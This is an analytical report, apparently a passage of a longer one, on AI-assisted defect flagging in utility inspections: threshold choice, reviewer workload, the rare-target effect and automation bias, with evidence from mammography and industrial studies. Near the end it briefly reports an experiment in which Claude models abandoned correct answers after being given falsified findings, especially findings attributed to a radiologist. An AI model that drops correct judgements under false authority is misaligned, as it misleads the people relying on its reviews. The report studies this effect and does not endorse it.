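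SewerAI could identify the miss by comparing the model's flags with a list of the 40 cross bores, which were known in advance. In ordinary use there is no such list, and the missed cross bore would have been in video that nobody watched.

These are all the vendor's figures. SewerAI's director of business development wrote Trenchless Technology's *AI & Cross Bores*, which also claims that the combined process found all 40. The article quotes a PG&E manager on the purpose of the inspection programme but not on the test, and PG&E does not seem to have published its own account of the results. However, the article says PG&E evaluated the software for more than two years before signing a multi-year contract, which suggests the company was satisfied.

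Cross bores were also far more common in the test sample than in the real sewers. Nearly 4% of the test videos showed one, while PG&E's inspections have found them in just under 0.3% of sewers. At that rate, the roughly 10,000 videos the contract covers each year might contain around 30 cross bores. The model missed one in 40 in the test, which would mean fewer than one miss a year. But one miss in 40 is also statistically compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 13%, or four a year.

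### One radiologist instead of two

The strongest evidence for a lighter review comes from medicine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to that arrangement or to one in which a model first scored each examination for risk. Examinations scored as low-risk went to one radiologist instead of two. The model also marked suspicious areas.

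The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and either before the next one or within two years. They are the nearest medical equivalent of silent misses, although some will have grown after the screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the model and 1.76 without it.

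Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with the model and 93 without it, and presents this as fewer missed cancers. A difference this small could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did so. Sensitivity was higher with the model, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

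This is good evidence that a model can be used to decide where a second reader is needed. It does not support leaving images unread, because a radiologist read every mammogram in the trial. Most of the utility arrangements described so far start with one inspector, so removing one reader would leave none. The radiologists using the model also saw its marks, so the trial cannot separate the benefit of the marks from the effect of removing a reader.

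Other differences make the result hard to transfer even to a utility with two reviewers. Mammograms are checked for one disease in standardised views, while a pole can have dozens of kinds of defect, photographed from varying angles and in varying light. Missed cancers also tend to be discovered eventually, because they cause symptoms that lead to a diagnosis. A cracked insulator can stay on a pole for years without failing, and when it does fail, nobody may think to check the old photographs. A utility could therefore cut its human review, hear of no missed defects for several years and wrongly conclude that the cut was safe.

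A utility that already has two people review each structure could still try something close to the Swedish design. It would keep one reviewer for every structure, use the model's scores to decide which structures get a second, and randomly assign lines to the new arrangement or the old one. The equivalent of an interval cancer would be a defect found later that was already visible in the stored photographs.

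## Setting the flagging threshold and staffing the review

A lower threshold catches more defects but gives reviewers more false alarms, so the right setting depends partly on how many structures they can review. When SDG&E started its drone programme, it expected more than 700,000 images of about 40,000 poles, according to Kaminsky, or about 18 per pole. Crews took about 40 per pole in the first phase, so the review was probably much more work than planned.

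### How long a review takes

Logic20/20, a consultancy, reports that inspectors at a California utility needed just over an hour to review each structure, which had 75 photographs on average. No utility seems to have published that review time itself, but the number of photographs is plausible for large transmission towers. PG&E processed 3.9 million images in 2020 and inspected 55,471 transmission structures in detail, according to the PG&E Currents article *With Help from Drones and Data, PG&E Aerial Inspections Reached New Heights*. That is about 70 images per structure if all the images showed those structures, which the article does not say.

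PG&E's reviewers work much faster. Filsinger Energy Partners reports that each completes about 40 desktop reviews a day, or one every 12 minutes in an eight-hour day. But these reviewers do quality control, rechecking inspections that others have finished, and a first inspection may well take longer. The daily average may also be lower than 40. PG&E planned about 187,000 quality control reviews for 2025 and had about 35 contractors to do them. If they all worked full time for 225 days, each would need to average only about 24 reviews a day.

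The table shows the person-days needed in the example at each speed. The 2,710 flags come from a lower threshold, explained below.

| Reviews per person per day | 1,240 flagged structures | 2,710 flagged structures | All 10,000 structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (PG&E's quality control) | 31 | 68 | 250 |
| 24 (the average PG&E's staffing implies) | 52 | 113 | 417 |
| 8 (about an hour each) | 155 | 339 | 1,250 |

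Real programmes are much larger than the example. Southern California Edison inspected 8,000 to 10,000 structures a week from the air around 2020, according to Energized by Edison's *SCE Drone Inspections Help Reduce Wildfire Risk*. If each reviewer handled 40 structures a day, that would keep 40 to 50 people busy. Head (2025) reports in *How Pacific Gas and Electric Company uses unmanned aircraft to augment services* that PG&E made more than 300,000 drone inspections in 2024, which would take more than 7,500 person-days to review at the same speed.

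A utility can also save time by giving reviewers fewer pictures of each structure. According to T&D World's *PG&E Submits 2026-2028 Wildfire Mitigation Plan*, PG&E plans extra reviews between the regular inspections it does every three years, using a smaller set of photographs chosen to show the riskiest conditions. This makes sense as an addition, but if the smaller set replaced the full one, some defects would again not appear in any photograph.

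### Comparing two thresholds

Suppose the example utility lowers its threshold. The model now flags 95% of the defective structures instead of 90%, but also 25% of the sound ones instead of 10%.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 270 | 285 |
| False alarms | 970 | 2,425 |
| Structures to review | 1,240 | 2,710 |
| Person-days at 40 a day | 31 | 68 |
| Precision | 22% | 11% |
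| Defects left unflagged | 30 | 15 |
| Defects found if reviewers confirm 90% of correct flags | 243 | about 257 |

The lower threshold halves the number of unflagged defects but more than doubles the review work. The extra work is much less productive than the averages suggest. Of the 1,470 structures added to the queue, only 15 have a defect, or about one in 98. That is still better than picking unflagged structures at random, where one in 292 has a defect. The team spends about an hour of reviewing for each defect it confirms at the higher threshold, and about 22 hours for each additional defect it finds at the lower one.

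The threshold also affects how many reviewers the utility needs. If the drones cover 500 structures a day, the model flags about 62 of them at the higher threshold and 136 at the lower one. Two reviewers can keep up with 62 a day, but 136 would require four. With three reviewers and the lower threshold, the backlog would grow by about 16 structures a day, and some urgent defects would wait in it. A utility that can't hire a fourth reviewer may be better off with a threshold between the two.

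To compare thresholds, the utility runs the model once on images of equipment whose true condition is known, saves every score, and counts the correct flags and false alarms each threshold would have produced. Those images need to include defects that an earlier version of the model missed, or every threshold will look safer than it is.

### Weighing a missed defect against reviewer time

Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if

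extra defects found × cost of missing one > extra reviews × cost of a review + extra wrong confirmations × cost of each.

The last term covers wrong confirmations, each of which sends a crew to a sound structure. Filsinger Energy Partners reports that PG&E estimated it avoided about $176 million in costs by cancelling over 24,000 tags in high-fire-threat areas in the first seven months of 2025. That is about $7,300 a tag, which can serve as a rough price for an unneeded repair.

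Suppose a reviewer costs $1,000 a day, or $25 a review, and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. The 1,470 extra reviews would cost about $37,000, and the 1,455 extra false alarms would lead to about 73 unneeded repairs, costing about $531,000. The total comes to about $42,000 for each of the 13.5 extra defects. Most of that is for the unneeded repairs, so checking confirmed flags again before the crew leaves could save more than speeding up the review.

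Whether a missed defect costs more than $42,000 depends mainly on the risk of wildfire. Kaminsky puts the average cost of a wildfire from one of SDG&E's high-priority findings at $829 million, with some locations above $5 billion. At that average, the lower threshold pays for itself if at least one in about 20,000 missed defects would cause such a fire before someone found the defect. Kaminsky argues that preventing a single fire would justify the drone programme's $350 million cost.

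However, the estimate assumes extreme fire weather and a fire that burns for 24 hours with nobody fighting it, and most failures happen in milder conditions. PG&E's record gives some idea of how rare catastrophic fires are. In July 2024 it had more than 10,000 open B tags, its third most urgent class, in high-fire-threat areas. Yet fires from its equipment destroyed no structures in the three years to 2025, according to Filsinger Energy Partners. If roughly 10,000 such tags were open throughout, that record is statistically compatible with any rate from zero to about one catastrophic fire per 10,000 tags a year, so it can't show whether the true rate is above or below one in 20,000. PG&E also cuts the power in dangerous weather, so its defects cause fewer fires than they otherwise would.

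Between 2022 and September 2025, PG&E recorded 600 equipment failures on structures that already had an open B tag. Each failure could cause an outage and require an emergency repair, even if it didn't start a fire.

### Separate thresholds for severe defects

The harm from a missed defect varies so much that a single threshold will be too high for some structures and too low for others. Catching a cracked insulator may justify dozens of false alarms above dry brush but not above a car park. According to SDG&E's risk models, a minority of its poles account for a large share of the fire risk. If the example utility applies the lower threshold only to the riskiest 15% of its structures, and these have average rates of defects and false alarms, it adds about 220 reviews. These take five and a half person-days, instead of the 37 needed to lower the threshold everywhere. The utility finds only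 two more defects, but they are on the structures where a miss could do the most damage.

The utility can also set a different threshold for each defect type, such as a low one for a part that could drop a live wire and a high one for a missing sign. It should choose each threshold from test results, since a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing for every type.

Severe defects provide very little test data. SDG&E's 365 Level 1 findings over five years, spread evenly over the twenty types of damage its platform covers, would be about 18 examples of each. If a model flagged 17 of 18, its measured sensitivity would be 94%, but its true sensitivity could be as low as 73%. It is safer to set the threshold low and accept the false alarms until the utility has collected more examples.

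### Why people miss rare defects

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers confirm 90% of correct flags at either threshold. This is probably too optimistic, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. The evidence for this effect comes from laboratories, airport security and medicine, and there seems to be no equivalent test with utility inspectors.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%. People then missed 30% of the targets, up from 7%. Later experiments found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

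*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Most compared a task in which about half the images had a target with one in which 2% to 5% did. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. But their ability to tell targets from other objects did not measurably change, and professionals did not differ significantly from novices.

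The true shift may be smaller. Small studies reported the largest effects, which can suggest that studies with weak results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had enough data to include. The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Utility reviewers rarely get feedback that quickly, so the laboratory results may overstate the problem for them.

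People also search less thoroughly when they expect to find nothing. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects in each image and decide more quickly that it contains no threat.

A small drop in reviewers' willingness to confirm flags could cancel the benefit of the lower threshold. If they confirm less than about 85% of the correct flags at that threshold, they find fewer than the 243 defects they would have found at the higher one.

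Signal detection theory, a standard mathematical model of such decisions, shows how easily this could happen. Each flag gives the reviewer an impression that it is a real defect, and the reviewer confirms the flag if that impression is stronger than a personal cutoff. The strengths of the impressions from real defects and from false alarms form two overlapping bell curves. For a reviewer who confirms 90% of correct flags and 5% of false alarms, the centres of the curves are 2.9 standard deviations apart. If the reviewer raises the cutoff by 0.3 standard deviations, the rates fall to 84% and 2.6%. The reviewer then confirms about 239 defects from the 2,710 flags, four fewer than from the 1,240 flags.

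A shift of 0.3 is about a third of the shift needed to explain the rise in misses from 7% to 30%. It may be too large for this case, since precision only falls from 22% to 11%. Caruso and colleagues found bigger shifts where the difference in prevalence was bigger, but all their comparisons started from a prevalence of around 50%, so their results don't show how much this smaller change matters.

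The same effect is also an argument for using a model. About one in 33 of the structures an unaided inspector sees has a serious defect, compared with more than one in five of the flagged structures a reviewer sees at the higher threshold. Reviewers should therefore be less likely than inspectors to miss defects because they are rare. Anyone who reviews the unflagged structures should be more likely to miss them, because only 0.3% of those structures have a defect. This person probably finds less than the assumed 80% of those defects.

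### False alarms and long shifts

Frequent false alarms may also make reviewers distrust the model (the cry-wolf effect). At 40 reviews a day, a reviewer sees about nine correct flags and 31 false alarms at the higher threshold, and about four correct flags and 36 false alarms at the lower one. Caruso and colleagues suggest that feedback increases the rare-target effect because most of it confirms that "no" was the correct answer. Repeatedly rejecting flags, and nearly always being right, may affect a reviewer the same way. This evidence is indirect because the experiments mostly involved searching images rather than judging a model's alarms.

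The best remedy is to remove false alarms that share a cause. If one unusual bracket produces 300 of the 970 false alarms, training the model to recognise it raises precision from 22% to 29% and saves seven or eight person-days. Before suppressing the bracket alarms, someone should check that none of those brackets is broken.

Attention may also decline during a shift. In classic vigilance experiments, people watch for brief, occasional signals and usually detect fewer of them as the session goes on. However, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those signals disappear, whereas a screening image stays on the display until the viewer moves on. A utility reviewer can also look at an image again, so the decline may be smaller.

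Head reports that PG&E limits the pilots of its laser-mapping aeroplanes to six hours of flying a day, because it decided that the usual limits did not prevent fatigue on flights needing intense concentration. A similar limit for reviewers would be a reasonable precaution. At 12 minutes a structure, each reviewer could complete 30 reviews a day. The 1,240 flags would then take 41 person-days instead of 31, and the 2,710 would take 90 instead of 68.

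If a reviewer works through each day's flags in order of score, most of the real defects come in the morning. The afternoon is then a long run of false alarms, and the few remaining defects appear when the reviewer is tired and no longer expects any. Shuffling the flags within each day avoids this and delays a finding by a few hours at most. Flags for possible emergencies should still go first.

### Breaks, quotas and mixed queues

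None of the rare-target experiments described here tested the effect of breaks. A utility that shuffles its flags could compare the share confirmed early and late in the day, but it would need a lot of data. If reviewers went from confirming 90% of correct flags to confirming 80%, the share of all flags they confirmed would fall only from about 20% to 17%. With 1,240 flags, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Until it has better data, a utility has to schedule breaks by judgement.

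A daily quota of structures can discourage reviewers from finding defects, because a defect takes longer to write up than a clean structure. Suppose each of the day's nine correct flags takes 30 minutes to assess and record. A reviewer who has to finish 40 structures in eight hours then has about seven minutes for each of the other 31. Setting daily hours instead of a quota, or giving extra credit for time spent on findings, removes this pressure.

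Slowing people down is unlikely to prevent rare-target misses by itself. Wolfe and colleagues made seven attempts to improve detection, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms.

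In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether the extra targets could be spread through the work instead. They had 102 students search for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in 10% of 250 displays. Each student also did a version with 50 extra displays that came with feedback. Half the students saw the extra displays in one burst. For the other half, the extra displays were scattered throughout and all contained a T. Both arrangements improved detection in the original displays without a noticeable increase in false alarms. The students also spent about 8% longer on displays without a T.

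Further experiments by the same group suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common and did not depend on the feedback. The extra targets mostly helped people find similar ones. A utility that plants only examples of cracked insulators in the queue should therefore not expect reviewers to get better at finding loose bolts. It would do better to plant examples of severe defects that reviewers seldom see.

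Planting examples at the same ratio of one to five would add 542 structures to the lower threshold's queue and take almost 14 more person-days. The share of structures with a defect would rise from 11% to 25%. If that raised the share of correct flags confirmed from 84% back to 90%, reviewers would find 17 more real defects. That is many more defects per added person-day than lowering the threshold would yield, but a result from students looking for letters may not carry over to trained inspectors looking at poles. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen.

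If a utility already plans to review some flagged and some unflagged structures, it can mix them in one queue and hide the flags without adding work. Suppose it adds a random tenth of the unflagged structures to the 1,240 flagged ones. About 13% of the combined queue then has a defect. This helps with the unflagged structures, because a reviewer who saw only those would expect almost no defects. But defects are rarer in the combined queue than among the flagged structures alone, so mixing is most useful when the purpose is to check the unflagged structures properly.

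Changing the question people answer has also worked, but only in a form that is hard to use. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues that eliminated the rare-target effect by asking people to pick the object most like the target, whether or not a target was there. The effect came back when other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen object was a target. A flagging model does roughly the first step and leaves the second to the reviewer, so it can't be expected to remove the effect.

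Incentives may help with severe defects. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal, although prevalence affected performance more than reward did. A utility could give more weight to severe defects when it assesses reviewers' work. In experiments, telling people they have missed more targets than they really have also works. A utility would probably lose its reviewers' trust if they found out, so it should report real misses instead.

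## Predicting how reviewers respond to a flag and to its absence

The experiments on rare targets mostly tested people who searched images without help. A reviewer who works with a model also has to decide how much weight to give a flag or its absence. No utility seems to have published how often its reviewers accept wrong flags or overlook defects that the model did not flag. PG&E's planned 2026 trial of its models would be a good opportunity to measure this. For now, the closest evidence comes from people who inspect aircraft, factory products and welds.

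### Inspectors who worked with a model

The study most similar to drone inspection of power lines is a master's thesis written with Boeing, *Autonomous Drone Assisted Aircraft Inspections* (Mighty, 2023). Four experienced inspectors examined the same aircraft: one in person, one from drone photographs, and two from the same photographs with marks added by a model trained on 2,000 inspection images. The model laid a grid over each photograph and coloured a square yellow if its confidence in a defect was 51% to 75%, and red if it was higher.

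The inspector who worked in person found 13 of the 23 known defects, and the one with unmarked photographs found 21. Mighty reports how the two inspectors who saw the model's marks handled its errors. The model raised eight false alarms, of which one inspector rejected three and the other rejected one, so together they accepted 12 of 16. It also missed seven defects, of which one inspector found two and the other found three, so together they overlooked 9 of 14.

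The inspector with unmarked photographs missed only two defects in all, so must have found at least five of the seven that the model missed. The two inspectors who saw the marks found an average of 2.5 of the seven. The marks may therefore have halved how many of these defects inspectors found.

This is a very rough estimate. The list of 23 defects included only what the two inspectors without the model had reported, so it overstates how well both of them did, and one inspector may simply be better than another. On a second aircraft, the inspector with photographs found only 10 of 19 defects, while the one working in person found 16. The model's counts are also slightly inconsistent. It reported 28 findings, and if eight were false, it should have missed three of the 23 defects, not seven. Perhaps several findings belonged to the same defect.

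The inspectors' comments help explain why they trusted the marks. They had never used such a model and did not know the concepts of a false alarm and a miss. When they were unsure about a marked area, they assumed that something was wrong there, because the model had been right about similar areas elsewhere. It often marked dirt and changes in paint colour as damage, and the inspectors could not check by touch because they were working from photographs. The grid and the scores also covered some of the tiny defects they were looking for.

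Mighty's main remedy is to show the marks only after the inspector has recorded findings from the plain image, which amounts to second reading done one image at a time. The thesis also recommends training inspectors in the model's limits, cleaning aircraft more thoroughly, and training the model on additional images of artificial damage on differently painted aircraft. Mighty did not test any of these.

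A much larger experiment in a Siemens electronics factory suggests the opposite. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had factory workers each judge 200 product photographs shown with a model's quality score, for 9,600 judgements in total. Workers who saw only the score found 82% of the defective products, while the model alone would have found 93%. These workers rejected 86% of the model's wrong results, so they weren't following it blindly. Their main problem was that they also rejected 6.5% of its correct results, which mattered because most of its results were correct.

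Other workers at the factory also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the suspected defect. They found 93% of the defective products and rejected 97% of the wrong results, without taking any longer. A box around a suspected crack gives a reviewer similar information, so power-line reviewers may behave more like these workers. But the factory task was much easier than inspecting a pole. Workers compared each product with a picture of a faultless one and took about five seconds to decide.

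Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, found that the same people trusted automation both too much and too little. Seventy trainee inspectors checked scans of a weld on a container for spent nuclear fuel. They believed that software had already analysed the scans, but Bertović had written the supposed results and deliberately included seven errors: three missed defects out of 36, two wrong measurements and two false alarms. On average, the trainees accepted 1.75 of the three misses and about half of the other errors.

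Of the 68 trainees in the final analysis, 52 also introduced at least one new error by altering results that were right. Overall, the trainees raised the detection rate from 91% to 94% but lowered the share of correctly measured defects from 94% to 86%. Bertović had no group working without the software's results, so the experiment cannot show how many of the missed defects people would have overlooked anyway.

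### Overlooking what the model missed

Other experiments did include an unaided group. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had non-pilots do a simulated flight task, with or without an automated aid that monitored the aircraft's systems. According to Bertović's summary, people with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while people without it noticed 97%. In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues (2012), up to half of those with an aid missed an error it made. Only one person working manually missed the same problem.

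Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found a similar effect in a task much closer to reviewing drone pictures. Experienced readers examined 60 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Software marked 10 of the 30 cancers correctly, marked the wrong place on 11 and left 9 unmarked. Readers who saw the marks detected significantly fewer of the unmarked and wrongly marked cancers than readers without the software. The size of the effect may not carry over to a real clinic, where cancer is much rarer and readers can discuss a case or look up other information.

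Professional airport screeners seem to resist omission errors better. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), 112 screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Software marked 48 of the 64 bombs. The screeners detected 90% to 93% of all bombs, so they found at least 60% of the 16 that the software missed. Huegli and colleagues argue that people cannot become complacent when only 48 of 80 marks are correct. They may be right, but every screener had the software, so some of the missed bombs could still be omission errors.

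In the same experiment, the software showed some groups of screeners false bomb alarms on bags that had a gun or knife elsewhere in the image. Their detection rate for knives was about 8 percentage points lower than that of screeners who saw false alarms only on harmless bags. The effect on guns, which are easier to see, was less clear. A model that wrongly flags a stain on an insulator could likewise distract a reviewer from a split crossarm in the same picture. Reviewers should therefore finish checking the picture after they reject a flag.

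An omission error can happen because the reviewer defers to the model, for example by noticing a faint crack, feeling unsure and letting it pass because the model didn't flag it. It can also come from lost attention, which researchers usually call complacency, when the reviewer never looks at that part of the picture because the model has seemed reliable so far.

Lost attention probably explains much of the problem. Bertović recorded the trainees' screens and found that those who accepted more than one of the software's misses had zoomed in on far fewer places. Dalilian and Nembhard (2024), in *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection*, recorded people's behaviour during a simulated drone inspection, either with an AI aid that was 80% accurate or with none. They linked missed information to how people moved their eyes over the scene in both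 conditions.

Some loss of attention is also reasonable, because defects are much rarer on unflagged structures. The rare-target effect would lower detection on unflagged images even if the inspector didn't trust the model at all.

A utility can often tell from its review software's logs whether a reviewer missed a crack because of deference to the AI or lost attention. If the reviewer never opened or enlarged the picture that shows the crack, the utility could require reviewers to open certain views of every pole. That requirement wouldn't help if the reviewer enlarged the crack and still passed the pole, but clearer reference pictures or a second opinion might.

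### Accepting what the model got wrong

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer after seeing a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestion was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

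These drops overstate the harm of wrong advice because they are measured against scores with correct advice, not scores with no advice. Without any advice, the inexperienced radiologists would probably have scored below 80%. The scale also has several levels, so a radiologist who moved one level towards the suggestion could count as wrong without having missed a cancer. A reviewer who only has to confirm or reject a flag may be harder to sway.

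Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, used a fairer baseline of no advice at all. They asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients with breathing failure. For conditions that the model got wrong, the clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without its predictions and 50% with them. With the predictions, they more often gave treatments that patients did not need and left out ones that they did. Hiding the wrong predictions recovered only part of the lost accuracy and made clinicians more likely to leave a condition untreated.

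People can also make commission errors when they have contrary evidence. In the flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues, 65% of the people with the aid followed a wrong recommendation even though other information in front of them contradicted it.

Utility reviewers will probably make fewer commission errors than these people did, because they hear about their mistakes and, at the example's precision of 22%, soon learn that most flags are wrong. If they accepted three quarters of the 970 false alarms, as Mighty's inspectors did, crews would drive out to about 730 sound structures. At PG&E's rough figure of $7,300 for an unneeded repair, that would waste more than $5 million, and the crews would complain long before the waste reached that amount.

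If the reviewer and the model both miss a defect, nobody complains, at least until the part fails. Reviewers are therefore likely to learn on the job to distrust flags, but not to distrust unflagged images. If so, omission errors are the more lasting problem for a utility, even though wrong suggestions caused the largest falls in performance in the medical experiments.

### Ignoring correct flags

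Reviewers who distrust flags can end up ignoring correct ones, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. In the airport experiment reported in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, only 30% of the alarms from software with a 20% false alarm rate were correct. Screeners ignored about half of its correct alarms on targets that were hard to see. When fewer than half of alarms are correct, the paper recommends giving people clear instructions on how to respond.

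The example model is well below that level, with a precision of 22% at the higher threshold and 11% at the lower one. If reviewers dismissed half of the correct flags, filtering would find 135 defects instead of 243. This is a worst case because the airport figure applies only to difficult targets, but the loss is larger than any plausible amount of deference would cause.

In experiments Bertović describes, between 55% and 84% of people using software to detect military targets relied on it too little. People are especially likely to lose trust in an aid that makes an obvious mistake on an easy case. A model that flags a bird's shadow as a crack may therefore damage reviewers' trust more than one that flags a doubtful scratch.

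Despite these problems, people usually perform better with an aid than alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields. People with an AI outperformed people without one by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large improvement. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI.

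The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In one set of experiments they describe, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together only 69%.

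It isn't obvious which case applies to a utility. In the example, the model finds 90% of defects and the inspector finds 80%. But if the inspector reports no defects on sound structures, the inspector classifies 99.4% of all structures correctly, compared with 90% for the model. Inspectors will most likely be good at rejecting false alarms and worse at recognising when the model has found a defect they would have missed.

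Results from working clinics are mixed too. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Fenton and colleagues in which older mammography software made readers worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue, lowering their score from 0.919 to 0.871 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the Swedish screening trial, which used a modern model, the share of cancers detected rose and the share of healthy women correctly cleared stayed the same. The quality of the model probably explains much of the difference, so a utility should be wary of applying results from one model to another.

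### What strengthens or weakens deference

Experience helps reviewers resist a model's errors, but not reliably. In Dratsch's study, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones but still got more than half of those cases wrong. In a study of professional pilots that Bertović describes, the more experienced pilots were less likely to notice what the automation had missed. Roy and colleagues cite an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues in which mammography software raised the sensitivity of the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered that of the six best by 14.5. A model's marks could similarly make good inspectors miss more defects while helping weaker ones, and an average over the whole team could hide this.

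Doing familiar work seems to matter more than expertise alone. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs, and when other studies of this kind did find bias, the evidence was much weaker. Many of the remaining studies paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and these workers had little reason to check the AI carefully. This is somewhat reassuring for utilities, although Dratsch's radiologists were also experts looking at familiar images.

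According to Bertović, making people accountable for their performance changed how students used an aid but had no such effect on professional pilots, possibly because pilots already feel responsible. Qualified electrical workers may resemble the pilots. The effect also depends on what reviewers are accountable for. If supervisors check only the flagged images, reviewers have a reason to take care over those and hurry through the rest.

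*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes the evidence that time pressure causes deference as inconsistent. It also identifies the difficulty of checking the aid's output as a possible cause. In utility inspection, that difficulty depends heavily on whether the aid has flagged something. A reviewer can check a marked crack in seconds, but must go through all 20 pictures of a pole to confirm that it has no unmarked defects. At PG&E's pace of 12 minutes per structure, the reviewer has 36 seconds for each picture, or about 10 seconds for a transmission tower with 70 pictures.

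The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra work. Review software can accidentally encourage omission errors in the same way if a reviewer can confirm a marked defect with one click but has to fill in a long form to add an unmarked one. Adding a defect should take no more work than confirming one.

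Warnings alone may achieve little. Bertović told half of the trainees that the software's results were almost always correct and the other half that they were not always correct. Afterwards, the two groups rated its performance about the same. But trainees who caught one of its errors early went on to accept fewer of the seven errors, 2.9 compared with 4.1 for the rest. Seeing the software fail may have made them more careful, or they may have caught the error early because they were already more careful.

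The evidence for practice with feedback is better, though still tentative. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis. Only 10 included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. With feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (by 0.12 standard deviations), and without it they did worse (by 0.17).

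The difference was larger where the AI also explained its output: 0.30 better with feedback and 0.31 worse without it. None of the studies varied feedback within one experiment, so other differences between them could explain the result. But an effect of feedback is plausible, because an explanation is more useful to people who have learned when to believe it.

Utility reviewers rarely get such feedback in normal work, and what they do get comes mostly from flagged structures. A utility can provide it in training by having reviewers practise on images with known answers. These images should include defects the model missed, so that reviewers learn what an unflagged defect looks like. Huegli's screeners, who did well on unmarked bombs, had been told the software's hit and false alarm rates and had practised on 66 images with feedback.

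Replacing the human reviewer with a second AI system would not necessarily remove deference to flags. Roy and colleagues asked four of Anthropic's Claude models yes-or-no questions about 20 medical images, then gave them a false finding. When the finding came from an analysis tool, the lowest-tier model abandoned 83% of its correct answers and the highest-tier model 8%. When the same finding was attributed to a radiologist, every model abandoned at least 77%. The experiment was very small, but it suggests that how a flag is presented to an AI reviewer could matter as much as the choice of model.

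### The cost in the example

With the model's marks on every image, the example's inspector finds 267 defects if the marks have no effect on the rest of the search, and 255 if deference halves detection on unflagged images. With deference, the inspector finds only 12 of the 30 defects that the model missed, instead of 24, so silent misses rise from 6 to 18. Checking the flagged images would not reveal this drop, because the inspector's detection rate on them has not changed.

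The table shows what would happen if the inspector's detection fell by the same proportion as in three of the experiments.

| Evidence | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid, where it was wrong | Found, of the 30 | Silent misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 80% | 80% | 24 | 6 |
| Clinicians (Jabbour and colleagues) | 62% | 50% | 19 | 11 |
| Simulated flight (Skitka and colleagues) | 97% | 59% | 15 | 15 |
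| Aircraft inspectors (Mighty) | At least 71% | 36% | At most 12 | At least 18 |

Halving is therefore a cautious but not extreme assumption. Only the smallest experiment, in which three inspectors looked at photographs of one aircraft, supports it directly. The clinicians' figure includes commission errors, and participants in the flight task monitored instruments rather than searching photographs.

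Even with 18 silent misses, the inspector finds 15 more defects with the model than the 240 found without it. The inspector finds 27 more among the flagged structures and 12 fewer among the unflagged ones. The utility could still be worse off if most of those 12 missed defects are of one dangerous type.

An inspector who ignored the marks entirely would lose 27 of the 267 defects, slightly more than the 24 lost by one who never looked beyond them. A utility that warns reviewers about automation bias so forcefully that they stop taking flags seriously could therefore lose more defects than it saves.

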